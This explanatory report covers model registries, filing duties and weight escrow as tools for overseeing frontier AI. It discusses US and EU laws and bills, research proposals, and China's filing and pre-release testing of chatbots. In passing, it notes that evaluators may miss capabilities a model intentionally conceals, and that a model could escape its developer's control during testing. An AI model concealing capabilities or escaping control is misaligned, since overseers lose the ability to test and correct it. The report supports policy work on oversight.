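# Model registries and weight escrow as tools for overseeing frontier AI

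## What it means to register, file, deposit or escrow an AI model

Model registries and weight escrow are ways for a government to keep information about advanced AI models, or copies of the models themselves. A registry is an official list of models or developers with set information about each. Filing goes further by requiring the developer to submit documents, and sometimes the model for testing, to an authority before offering a service. In a deposit, someone other than the developer keeps a copy of the code or weights for safekeeping or inspection. Escrow is a deposit with a third party who must hand over the copy if an agreed condition occurs, such as a bankruptcy or a court order, and must otherwise keep it sealed.

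The differences between registering, filing, depositing and escrowing a model matter because what an authority can check depends on whether it holds a company's address or a working copy of its model.

### Weights, frontier models and hashes

The model behind a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the output, and the final values are the model's weights. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill revising the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of the same models, uses nearly the same wording.

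Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) describes how the leading American developers have traditionally kept their weights private, running the models on their own servers and selling access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so users can run the models themselves.

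A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and there are at least three ways to set the threshold. Both bills use computing power, and cover a model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Running without pause, 100,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would need a little under twelve days for that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses capability instead, and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. The White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the head of the National Security Agency to set the threshold using classified tests of a model's skill at cyber operations.

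The choice of criterion decides which models end up on a list. A compute threshold is easy to apply early because a developer can work out its computing budget before training starts, but compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) preferred capability tests but judged those of 2024 inadequate, so they settled on compute, model size and quantity of training data. A classified test comes closer to measuring the danger that worries the government, but outsiders cannot check which models it covers.

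A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single weight changes the hash. Nobody can rebuild the file from its hash, so a developer can share the hash without giving away the model.

### What an authority can hold

The arrangements fall into a rough order according to what ends up in the authority's hands.

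| The authority holds | What it then knows | What it still takes on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| A name | Who the developer is and whom to contact | Everything about the model |
| A description | What the developer has put on record | Whether the record is true and complete |
| A chance to question the model | How the model answered the authority's questions | That the public will get the same model, set up the same way |
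| A hash | Which file the developer has committed itself to | What the file contains and does |
| A sealed copy | That a file with that hash will still exist later | That the file is a complete, working model |
| A copy it may run | What the model does under the authority's own tests | How training went, how the live service works, what other models exist |

Registration can mean identifying the developer rather than the model, so that a regulator knows whom to contact and whom to sue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to file a statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, with a penalty of $10,000 for each day without one. The statement covers the company's identity, offices, main owners and three points of contact, but has no field for the model. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a similar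 requirement in New York, covering identity, contact information and, for closely held companies, ownership.

A register can also include a description of the model itself. The register that McKernon and colleagues propose would record a model's size, training compute, training data, general architecture and test results, among other things, but their summary of the fields includes neither a hash nor a copy of the weights. The developer would supply all the information. The law can punish false entries, and the FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for knowingly inaccurate statements in its public report on a new model. But a fine deters lying only if someone can detect the lie, and a written description gives the authority little means of doing so.

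Questioning the model produces the first evidence that the developer did not write. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines this "black-box access" as sending queries and examining outputs without seeing the model's internals. The June executive order sets up a voluntary scheme in which the government may have access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had only under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answers show only how the model responded to the questions asked during testing. Drawing out the most a model can do, which evaluators call elicitation, may take further training or better tools. Brundage and colleagues say a few weeks of API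 testing cannot detect capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed systems or intentional concealment.

An authority can hold more of a model without knowing more about how it behaves. If it has only a hash of the model file, it knows less about the model's behaviour than a tester who has questioned the model for one afternoon. The hash does commit the developer to one file, because a different file produced later will not match it. It is harder to establish whether a match shows anything about the model the company is running on its servers. A sealed copy also preserves the evidence, since the developer can no longer lose, alter or delete the only copy. But a custodian who may not open the deposit cannot tell a frontier model from a file of random numbers of the same size.

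A permanent deposit is useful after something has gone wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical outside regulator as an investigator who arrives late, sees only inputs and outputs, and needs the model holder's cooperation for deeper access. A deposit would make the regulator less dependent on that cooperation.

An authority can learn more about a model if it may run its copy. Testers can then examine the model's internal activity, retrain it, and remove its tendency to refuse requests. They still can't see the training data or other models the company keeps for internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer some of the same tools through an API while keeping the weights to itself. But a copy makes the authority independent of the developer. It can test whenever it likes, without being observed, and can continue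 after the company has withdrawn the model or gone out of business.

Registration gives an authority the model's name and usually a description. Filing gives the authority a description and sometimes a chance to ask questions. A deposit may be sealed or runnable, and an escrow deposit normally starts sealed and becomes runnable when a release condition occurs. A hash can accompany any of these.

### Why the weights are not the product

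A model with one trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte if each parameter is stored as one byte, or two terabytes at two bytes each. Either file would fit on an ordinary hard drive, so storage is no obstacle to a deposit. The small size is also why theft is a worry.

If the developer hands over only that drive, the authority has a trillion numbers and no indication of how they fit together. To run the model, it also needs the architecture, which is the plan of layers and connections that the numbers fill, and the inference code that carries out the calculations. It needs the tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces the model takes as input and turns the output back into text. With the wrong tokenizer, the model produces nonsense. The authority also needs hardware. If one AI chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone fill five chips, and answering questions takes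 more memory.

Even when the authority can run the model, it does not have the full service that customers use. The live service adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Filters screen the model's inputs and outputs, and tools let it search the web, run programs or act on a customer's files. The developer can change any of these in an afternoon without changing the weights, so the deposited hash would stay the same even though the product had changed. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that switching on a tool or relaxing a filter can materially alter how much harm the same model may do.

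When tested bare, the imagined model may look more dangerous than the service because it lacks the filters, and it may also look less capable because it lacks the tools. A thief would get the bare version, so tests of that version are right for judging the risks of theft. They are a poor guide to the product unless the developer also deposits the rest of the system and keeps the deposit up to date.

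The EU's AI Act also distinguishes models from systems. A recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents* treats models as essential parts of AI systems that need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count processing units, memory and networking equipment among the components that let a system function. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a review that screened 896 academic papers, defines a model as trained parameters plus architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface.

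Two of their cases show why an overseer should care. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model, because the parts they had added had drawn out the behaviour. An inspector with a perfect copy of the model could have missed the cause entirely. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the handling of personal data in training, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service. Any personal data the model had absorbed may well have stayed in the weights, since changes to the service could not remove it.

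An investigator may therefore want records that an authority holding only the deposited weights would not have. *AI Forensics* lists the logs, system prompts and traces of tool use that a business has when it builds on another company's model. These would show what a service did on the day of an accident.

### The open-weight case

Open-weight models are a hard test for these definitions because anyone can already hold a copy of the weights, the strongest item in the table. A regulator that wants a copy to run can download one. An escrow agent would have no secret to keep, and a release condition would have no effect. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and depositing an official copy does not restore that control.

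A registry entry would still add something. It would name a responsible party, which a download page may not do. It could record the training data and compute, which nobody can simply read off the weights, and the hash of the original release, so that a hospital or a ministry could tell the developer's file from one that a stranger had altered and reposted. The legal definitions already reach this far. Both the New York bill and the FRONTIER Act define deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which describes publishing weights rather well. (A sealed deposit for safekeeping is none of those things. The bills exempt copies handed over mainly for development or evaluation, and do not mention storage.)

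An official deposit adds less when a model's weights are already public. It would preserve a reference copy if the developer took the original down, and it might include versions that the developer never published. It would be more useful in the weeks before release, because nobody can recall an open model, whereas a company can withdraw a closed one from its servers the day a tester finds a serious flaw. Yet *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the new federal review exempts open-weight models made by US companies. If the purpose is to catch dangerous abilities before they spread, the review exempts the models for which finding those abilities after release helps least.

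The phrase "the deployed service" also loses its meaning here, because thousands of users build their own services from the same file, with their own prompts and filters or with none. No deposit by the original developer could cover them all.

### Two claims about deposits

Supporters can argue that deposits make safety oversight possible. On this view, an authority that has only a model's name and description depends on the company it is supposed to check, and one that questions the model through the company's own interface depends on it almost as much. Charnock and colleagues give this argument some technical support: deeper access lets evaluators find dangerous capabilities that questioning alone would miss. An authority with its own copy could look for these capabilities without asking permission, and could examine the copy again after an accident.

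The opposing claim is that deposits mainly extend state control over what models say and who may use them. McKernon and colleagues describe China's algorithm registry as designed primarily to manage generative AI's effect on public opinion. They deny that their own proposal is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but list licensing, tiered access and mandatory off-switches among the measures a registry could later support. In the United States, the June executive order states that its model-access provisions should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. By July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, and in October the government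 had still not published the system's rules.

The American episode suggests that a scheme for early access can turn into a say over who else gets access. But it also suggests that a government can gain that say without holding anyone's weights, so a deposit may add less to state power than its critics fear. The two claims are also compatible, since a copy that can be tested for help with weapons can be tested for forbidden opinions too. Vagle says it is unclear whether American law treats weights as speech, and argues that any regime for licensing them should carry First Amendment protections either way.

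## Registries of frontier models

Registration is the lightest of these arrangements, and the case for it rests mainly on two documents. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued for it in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a short commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A year later, McKernon and colleagues developed the idea into a detailed design. The two documents are not independent, since Hadfield co-wrote both, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the second.

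### The case for a registry

The argument for registries starts from how little governments knew. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues wrote that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about generative AI, and that companies could only guess what their competitors had. This is now partly out of date, because California requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model. Officials there no longer rely on voluntary disclosure, although the companies still write the reports.

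Hadfield and colleagues also argue from legitimacy. They object to letting executives who legally answer only to shareholders decide how fast to release a powerful technology and how much harm to accept in exchange for its benefits. A government can't take part in those decisions without information. This is hard to dispute, but it would support audits or inspections just as well as a register.

Much of the case for model registries rests on comparisons with other industries. Corporations, securities dealers, companies that handle nuclear material and laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens all register. McKernon and colleagues explain that a company that registers must name an agent who can accept court papers, and that a regulator enforcing a rule against a model needs such an agent too. But the closest comparisons involve much more than filing a form. Under the American program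 for dangerous pathogens and toxins, officials inspect laboratories to confirm what they have disclosed and run background checks on key people. Neither proposal includes an equivalent for AI.

Supporters also say registration would place little burden on developers. Developers already have most of the information, the government would keep it confidential, and under the 2023 proposal they would not have to hand over the model or its training data.

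Hadfield and colleagues also expect that, because the duty is so light, responsible companies would comply and anyone who avoided registering would attract the attention of law enforcement. This is probably their weakest premise, because officials hardly need a register to find frontier developers. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten American companies at the frontier. The developers that a government would most like to expose may be abroad, where its registration law is hard to enforce.

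The remaining premise is that later rules will depend on the information in the register. A legislature that wants stronger security for models with biological capabilities first has to know which models have them. Officials who spend a few years reading entries should also learn enough to write better rules, or to see that a proposed rule is pointless. This is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't require the register to prevent any harm by itself.

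### What developers would have to record

In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed that developers register models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Developers would report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security run the register, and think existing export-control and related laws might allow it to start without new legislation.

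The 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues is much more specific. Developers would report the number of parameters and the training compute to within 10 percent, and the quantity of training data to within 5 percent. They would also say whether the weights, data and code are public, how they protect the weights, which evaluations they ran and with what results, what the model is for, and how they monitor it after release. They would describe the architecture in enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones, but not enough for anyone to copy it.

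The register would deliberately leave out the source and copyright status of training data, because McKernon and colleagues expected companies to fight that requirement. It would also leave out the location of data centers, since a list of them would help saboteurs. McKernon and colleagues point out that hackers took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015. A government must be able to protect the secrets it collects, and this matters far more for model weights than for registration forms.

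Any one of four tests would bring a model onto the 2024 register:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one;
- at least 10¹² parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10²³ operations, if the developer trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if someone has shown that it makes such work easier.

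McKernon and colleagues set the thresholds to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. Developers would register a model before giving the public access and check their entries twice a year. They could group related models into a family. A new version would then need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous best by about 20 percent in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability, or if two years had passed. For smaller changes, developers would report only the new version's name.

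Both proposals rely on customers for enforcement. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so that buyers would ask for proof of registration. McKernon and colleagues would add a public search page and a digital certificate, and would fine businesses that failed to check. A phone maker, for example, would presumably ask its supplier whether a model was registered to avoid a fine for building in an unregistered one. Developers themselves would pay fines, either a percentage of annual turnover or a daily amount.

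Under the 2023 proposal, an inadequate or deceptive disclosure would lead at a minimum to de-registration, after which nobody could lawfully use the model. Officials could therefore take a model off the market by de-registering it. McKernon and colleagues insist that a registry should carry no licensing requirements, and it would differ from a license as long as the office had to accept every complete and truthful entry. But if officials could reject an entry as inadequate because they disliked the model's test results or the opinions in its output, the registry would work as a license. Neither proposal sets out a process for appealing these decisions.

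### What governments have enacted

No government outside China, which has its own filing system, has adopted anything close to the 2024 design. American lawmakers have mostly required reports or lists of companies, while the EU keeps a list of models.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must act | What the authority receives | Official list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 | Companies training or planning a model above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Training plans, security measures, ownership of the weights, safety test results | No |
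| EU AI Act | The duties began in August 2025, the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A notice within two weeks, with evidence on whether the model meets the threshold | Yes, of models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Incident reports and, from large developers, summaries of risk from internal use | No |
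| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; only large ones file the statement | A disclosure statement and fee, and incident reports | Yes, of developers |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A bill; no House floor action by mid-September | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; only large ones file the statement | A yearly disclosure statement and fee, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Yes, of developers |

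The 2023 executive order came closest to giving the federal government up-to-date information on frontier training. It covered planned training as well as finished models, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would include plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would burden companies without giving the government much more information than twice-yearly ones. The question became moot when the order was revoked.

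In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if no one has reported it. The Commission must publish a current list of these models while protecting trade secrets. Hadfield and colleagues criticized a draft of the AI Act that would have put details of foundation models in a public database. The final version is closer to what they wanted, since the details go to the regulator and the public gets a list.

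The EU threshold is also a tenth of the American one. The cluster of 100,000 chips that would take almost twelve days to reach the American threshold would reach the European one in about 28 hours.

California's law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and model reports on their own websites and to send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state doesn't have to keep a register of models, though a researcher could compile one from those websites. New York will have a register of companies, run by an office in its Department of Financial Services. The disclosure statement describes the company rather than its models, so it is closer to a business license application than to an entry in a model registry.

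The FRONTIER Act would do much the same nationally. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on July 23 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. A draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The New York register could be short-lived if Congress revives that idea. Congress is moving slowly, however. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17.

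The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would, as introduced, require a large developer to renew its statement every year, or sooner if a frontier model changed owners. The Commerce Department would publish the list of companies without their contact details. A full year without a statement would cost $3.65 million in daily fines. For a company with $5 billion in revenue over three years, that is about 0.2 percent of its average annual revenue. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, which would probably worry the company more.

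### Capable models below the threshold

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, along with o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the two models to argue against compute thresholds. They think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. A Microsoft paper they cite put o1-mini at roughly 100 billion parameters, though they caution that the figure could be wrong.

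Some arithmetic shows how far below the line such a model could be. A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for the main training run as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The largest training set that McKernon and colleagues knew of in 2024 had about 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens. A model with 10¹¹ parameters trained on all of it would use about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the American threshold and just under the European one, before counting any reinforcement learning.

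The extra tests in the 2024 design would not have helped much. The same imaginary model has a tenth of the active parameters and about a sixth of the training data needed to qualify. Only the fourth test could catch it, and only if someone had shown that it made cyberattacks or other dangerous work easier. When its simpler measures fail, the design therefore relies on the capability tests that McKernon and colleagues distrusted.

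Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is becoming harder to define. It is unclear whether it should include the compute another model used to generate training data, or how to count a run that crashed and restarted or a model that keeps learning after release. The FRONTIER Act settles one such question by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't count the compute a model uses while answering, even though giving a reasoning model more time can make it more capable. McKernon and colleagues would record the total capacity of the clusters that run a developer's models, which gives a rough idea of how much time the company can give them to reason.

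A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because more ordinary models will exceed it as chips get cheaper. Officials then spend their time on the wrong ones. Testing directly for dangerous abilities would avoid this, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would reward developers for not looking for those abilities.

These problems are worse for a liability law than for a registry. If developers above the threshold only have to file a form, including a few harmless models does little harm, so a government can set the threshold low to avoid missing dangerous ones. The EU has partly done this, and the Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵ floating-point operations on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. By contrast, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation but not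 lower it, so officials who discovered a dangerous class of smaller models would have to ask Congress to lower it.

### Entries that nobody checks

Technical claims in a register are harder to verify than company names, and McKernon and colleagues are vague about who would verify them. They want reported compute to fall within 10 percent of an independent assessment, but their initial design does not assign anyone to make that assessment. They mention audits only as something a registry might later support. Until then, the main safeguard would be the penalty for breaking the rules.

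The penalty gives developers some reason to report accurately. A false statement to a regulator gives prosecutors a simpler case than a vague promise on a website, and a company's lawyers will read the form before it is submitted. Officials can also check the fields against one another. If a developer reports 400 billion active parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and 10²⁵ operations, the rule of thumb for training compute gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and an official should ask about the difference. However, a careful liar would make all three numbers agree, and there is no similar formula for checking safety test results.

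McKernon and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a precedent for heavy penalties, because the company paid $4.3 billion after installing software to cheat emissions tests. The case also supports their critics, since regulators had Volkswagen's paperwork all along and the cheating was discovered after outside researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road.

The FRONTIER Act would add some outside checks. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year, with access to records, staff and systems, to determine whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest companies would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would have to report to the government at least every six months and disclose any limits the company had placed on its access. These checks go well beyond the registration clause, which requires little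 information that a developer would have reason to falsify.

The developer, however, would choose and pay the annual auditor, although the bill forbids payment that depends on the result and bars financial ties between the two. McKernon and colleagues cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft as warnings about leaving oversight to private parties. They would therefore keep the registry's own work inside government. Government powers to test a model or demand its weights would provide a more direct check.

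### Should the law list companies instead?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger for regulation on the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators can understand a spending figure more easily than a training method.

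One objection to model registries is that some dangers don't belong to any one model, so a register with one entry per model has no obvious place to record them. A thief might steal a training technique rather than weights. An employee might deliberately disable a safety system. Two models that look acceptable separately could be dangerous together, for instance if one is a skilled agent without biological knowledge and the other is a weak model with plenty of it.

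A company-based law also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. Under the 2024 family rule, a developer could report a major update as only a version name if it stayed within 20 percent on every measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each company report important new capabilities at regular intervals, and report again before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or risk of severe harm, whatever the company calls the change.

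They consider two objections themselves. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but courts and regulators have long experience in treating related companies as one, and this would be conspicuous in an industry with so few firms. The second, which they find harder to answer, is that dangerous capabilities will spread to many smaller developers. They concede that a law aimed at the biggest spenders would then be insufficient and that they have no very good answer for the smaller developers.

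A law that regulates companies could still require them to list their models, since the argument for regulating companies is mostly about which ones the law should cover. Recent American laws combine the two approaches, as does the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill starts with training compute, then limits registration to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A smaller developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations would not have to register, but it would still have to publish a report on release and notify the government of serious incidents.

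If a registry lists only companies, someone investigating an accident would know whom to call at the developer but might not know which of its models was involved, or whether the same model is running somewhere else. With a model entry that includes a version history, the investigator could find this out sooner, provided the company had kept the entry current.

### A model that never leaves the company

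A developer could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and never release it, using it only internally to write code, design the next model and trade on the markets. The model would then have no customers to ask for a registration certificate.

The 2024 design would not cover this model, because it requires registration only before public deployment. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm before then, by escaping its developer's control during testing or by being stolen. They still chose release as the trigger because information registered earlier would be less reliable, companies train many models that they never deploy, and wider access creates more chances for misuse. They leave oversight during development as a long-term goal, for which governments would need more capacity. Hadfield and colleagues come closer to covering this model. They want to know who is training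 the most advanced models, and they would bar both developers and customers from using unregistered ones. But they don't specify when developers must register a model, and they rely mostly on customers to check registration, which doesn't help here because this model has no customers.

The revoked 2023 order would have applied to the model during planning. The EU's duty can also start before training ends, since a developer knows roughly how much compute it has set aside. But the duty applies to companies that place models on the market. A recital to the AI Act excludes a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps design its successor could arguably qualify for this exclusion.

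California oversees internal use better, even without a registry. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would impose a similar duty and require its verifiers to consider internal use at the largest companies. Officials would learn something about the danger from the summary, but the bill does not require it to list each internal model or give its size and training compute. The detailed public report on a model is due only at deployment.

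The definition of a large developer also has a gap. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, spend it on training and sell nothing. Without $50 million in revenue, it would not count as large under the FRONTIER Act, however powerful its model, so it would not have to register or send the quarterly summaries. California's revenue test would exclude it too. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose has no revenue condition, so it would cover the laboratory.

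A model registry could also cover unreleased models if developers had to register when they committed the compute for a training run. The first entry would need only the company's name, the planned compute and the intended start date. The developer could add the model's size, test results and internal uses as they became known, and mark the entry closed if it abandoned the run. Registering this early would produce more entries, including some for models that were never finished. A leak would also reveal a great deal to competitors, so the office holding the registry would need better security than an ordinary business register.

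## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI

China has required companies to file certain algorithms with the state since March 2022, and since 2023 it has put generative AI through a stricter procedure. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs both. While American officials mostly have to rely on what a developer writes about its model, Chinese officials also test a chatbot's answers before the public can use it, and they can keep it offline until they are satisfied.

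The work a company has to do depends on whether algorithm filing, service filing or product registration applies to it. English-language reports often don't distinguish between these procedures, and refer to "the algorithm registry" or use "registration" for every part of the system.

### Three procedures

China's filing system began with a regulation on recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products that a user sees. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write in their overview *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the regulation covers programs that generate content, personalize feeds, rank items, filter search results or make dispatching decisions. A company must file if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", roughly meaning that it could shape what people think or move them to act together. A regulation in force since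 January 2023 extended this duty to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, sound, images or virtual characters.

Service filing applies to generative AI offered to the public, such as chatbots and image generators. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the CAC had built it as a second, much harder procedure alongside the existing algorithm filing. The article draws on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The 2023 rules on generative AI, known as the Interim Measures, do not seem to require this second procedure. Article 17 requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, as the older regulations did. One lawyer explained the gap between the text and the practice: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making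 may follow later."

If an app gets its answers from another company's model that has already been through service filing, the app's maker only has to complete product registration with the local cyberspace office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of approved services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts these products separately from the filed services.

### One chatbot, from application to public listing

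A company that has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public would usually begin with an algorithm filing on the CAC's website. The form covers the company's name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the text that the public will see. Under the recommendation rules, companies have ten working days after launch to file, so the system's designers probably intended a simple register. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this step is still largely a formality. A company may have to file twice for one model. Baidu, for example, has one filing for its consumer chatbot, ERNIE, and another as a supplier of the same technology to businesses.

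For some products the process ends there, but a public chatbot must also go through service filing. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether the company applies for this or waits for the CAC to ask. Either way, the company sends documents to the Shanghai office of the CAC, and Bit Wise names five of them:

- a security self-assessment report;
- the service agreement for the model;
- the rules that workers follow when they label training data;
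- the list of keywords that the service blocks;
- the set of questions that the company used to test the model.

The company also creates test accounts so officials can log in and question the chatbot before release. The CAC has not published its questions. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests would focus mainly on the content of the answers. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones.

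There is no fixed number of test rounds. If officials aren't satisfied with the model's answers, the company fine-tunes it and they test it again. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and resubmit, though some companies may repeat this for a long time. Sources disagree on whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the documents to the central CAC.

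Once the central CAC has accepted the filing, the Shanghai office adds the chatbot to its public list. The list had 211 services by August 3, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). The central CAC then includes the chatbot in a national notice, which it issued every two months in 2026. The company has to show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

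If a second company builds a homework helper on the Shanghai model, it registers the helper with its own local office and displays the number that office issues. Officials seem to stay in touch with the first company after launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

Scholars have disagreed about whether these requirements amount to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that many companies only have to register their security assessments with a local office, but Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, since officials can hold up even a truthful application if they dislike the model's answers. Algorithm filing alone fits Zhang's description better.

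These interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing. One said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering sending only high-risk models through the full process. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and reduce companies' costs.

### What companies hand over

Companies do not routinely hand over source code or model weights, as far as the known filing documents show.

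In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) concluded that the new filing duty did not appear to give the government direct access to companies' algorithms or the underlying code, as some people then believed it did. They checked that belief against the filing website's user manual, which anyone could download, and said that further reporting supported their conclusion.

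The manual shows that companies disclose more than appears in the public entries. They must name every open-source and self-built dataset used in training and give its source. They must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload the self-assessment as a PDF. The manual gives only the titles of other sections, such as "Algorithm Strategy", so it is unclear what companies must disclose in them.

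The documents for service filing also suggest that companies don't routinely hand over code or weights. Bit Wise names five documents, none of which contains either. Officials question the model through an account, while the company keeps the model itself. The CAC could still demand more in a particular investigation, which a list of routine documents would not show.

The CAC has a description of the model and can question it, but does not hold a deposited copy of its weights. The known filing documents do not include a hash either. If the Shanghai company replaced its model the week after approval, the filing number on its website would stay the same. Unless the company reported the change, officials would have to notice it from the chatbot's answers.

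Code might not have helped the CAC much in the early years. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials. The keyword list and the test questions are easier to use because officials can read which words a company blocks and which questions it chose to ask, and then ask different ones.

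### The tests in the national standard

The CAC's own questions are secret, but a public national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the tests that companies should run themselves. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but this one exists partly to support filing and registration, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

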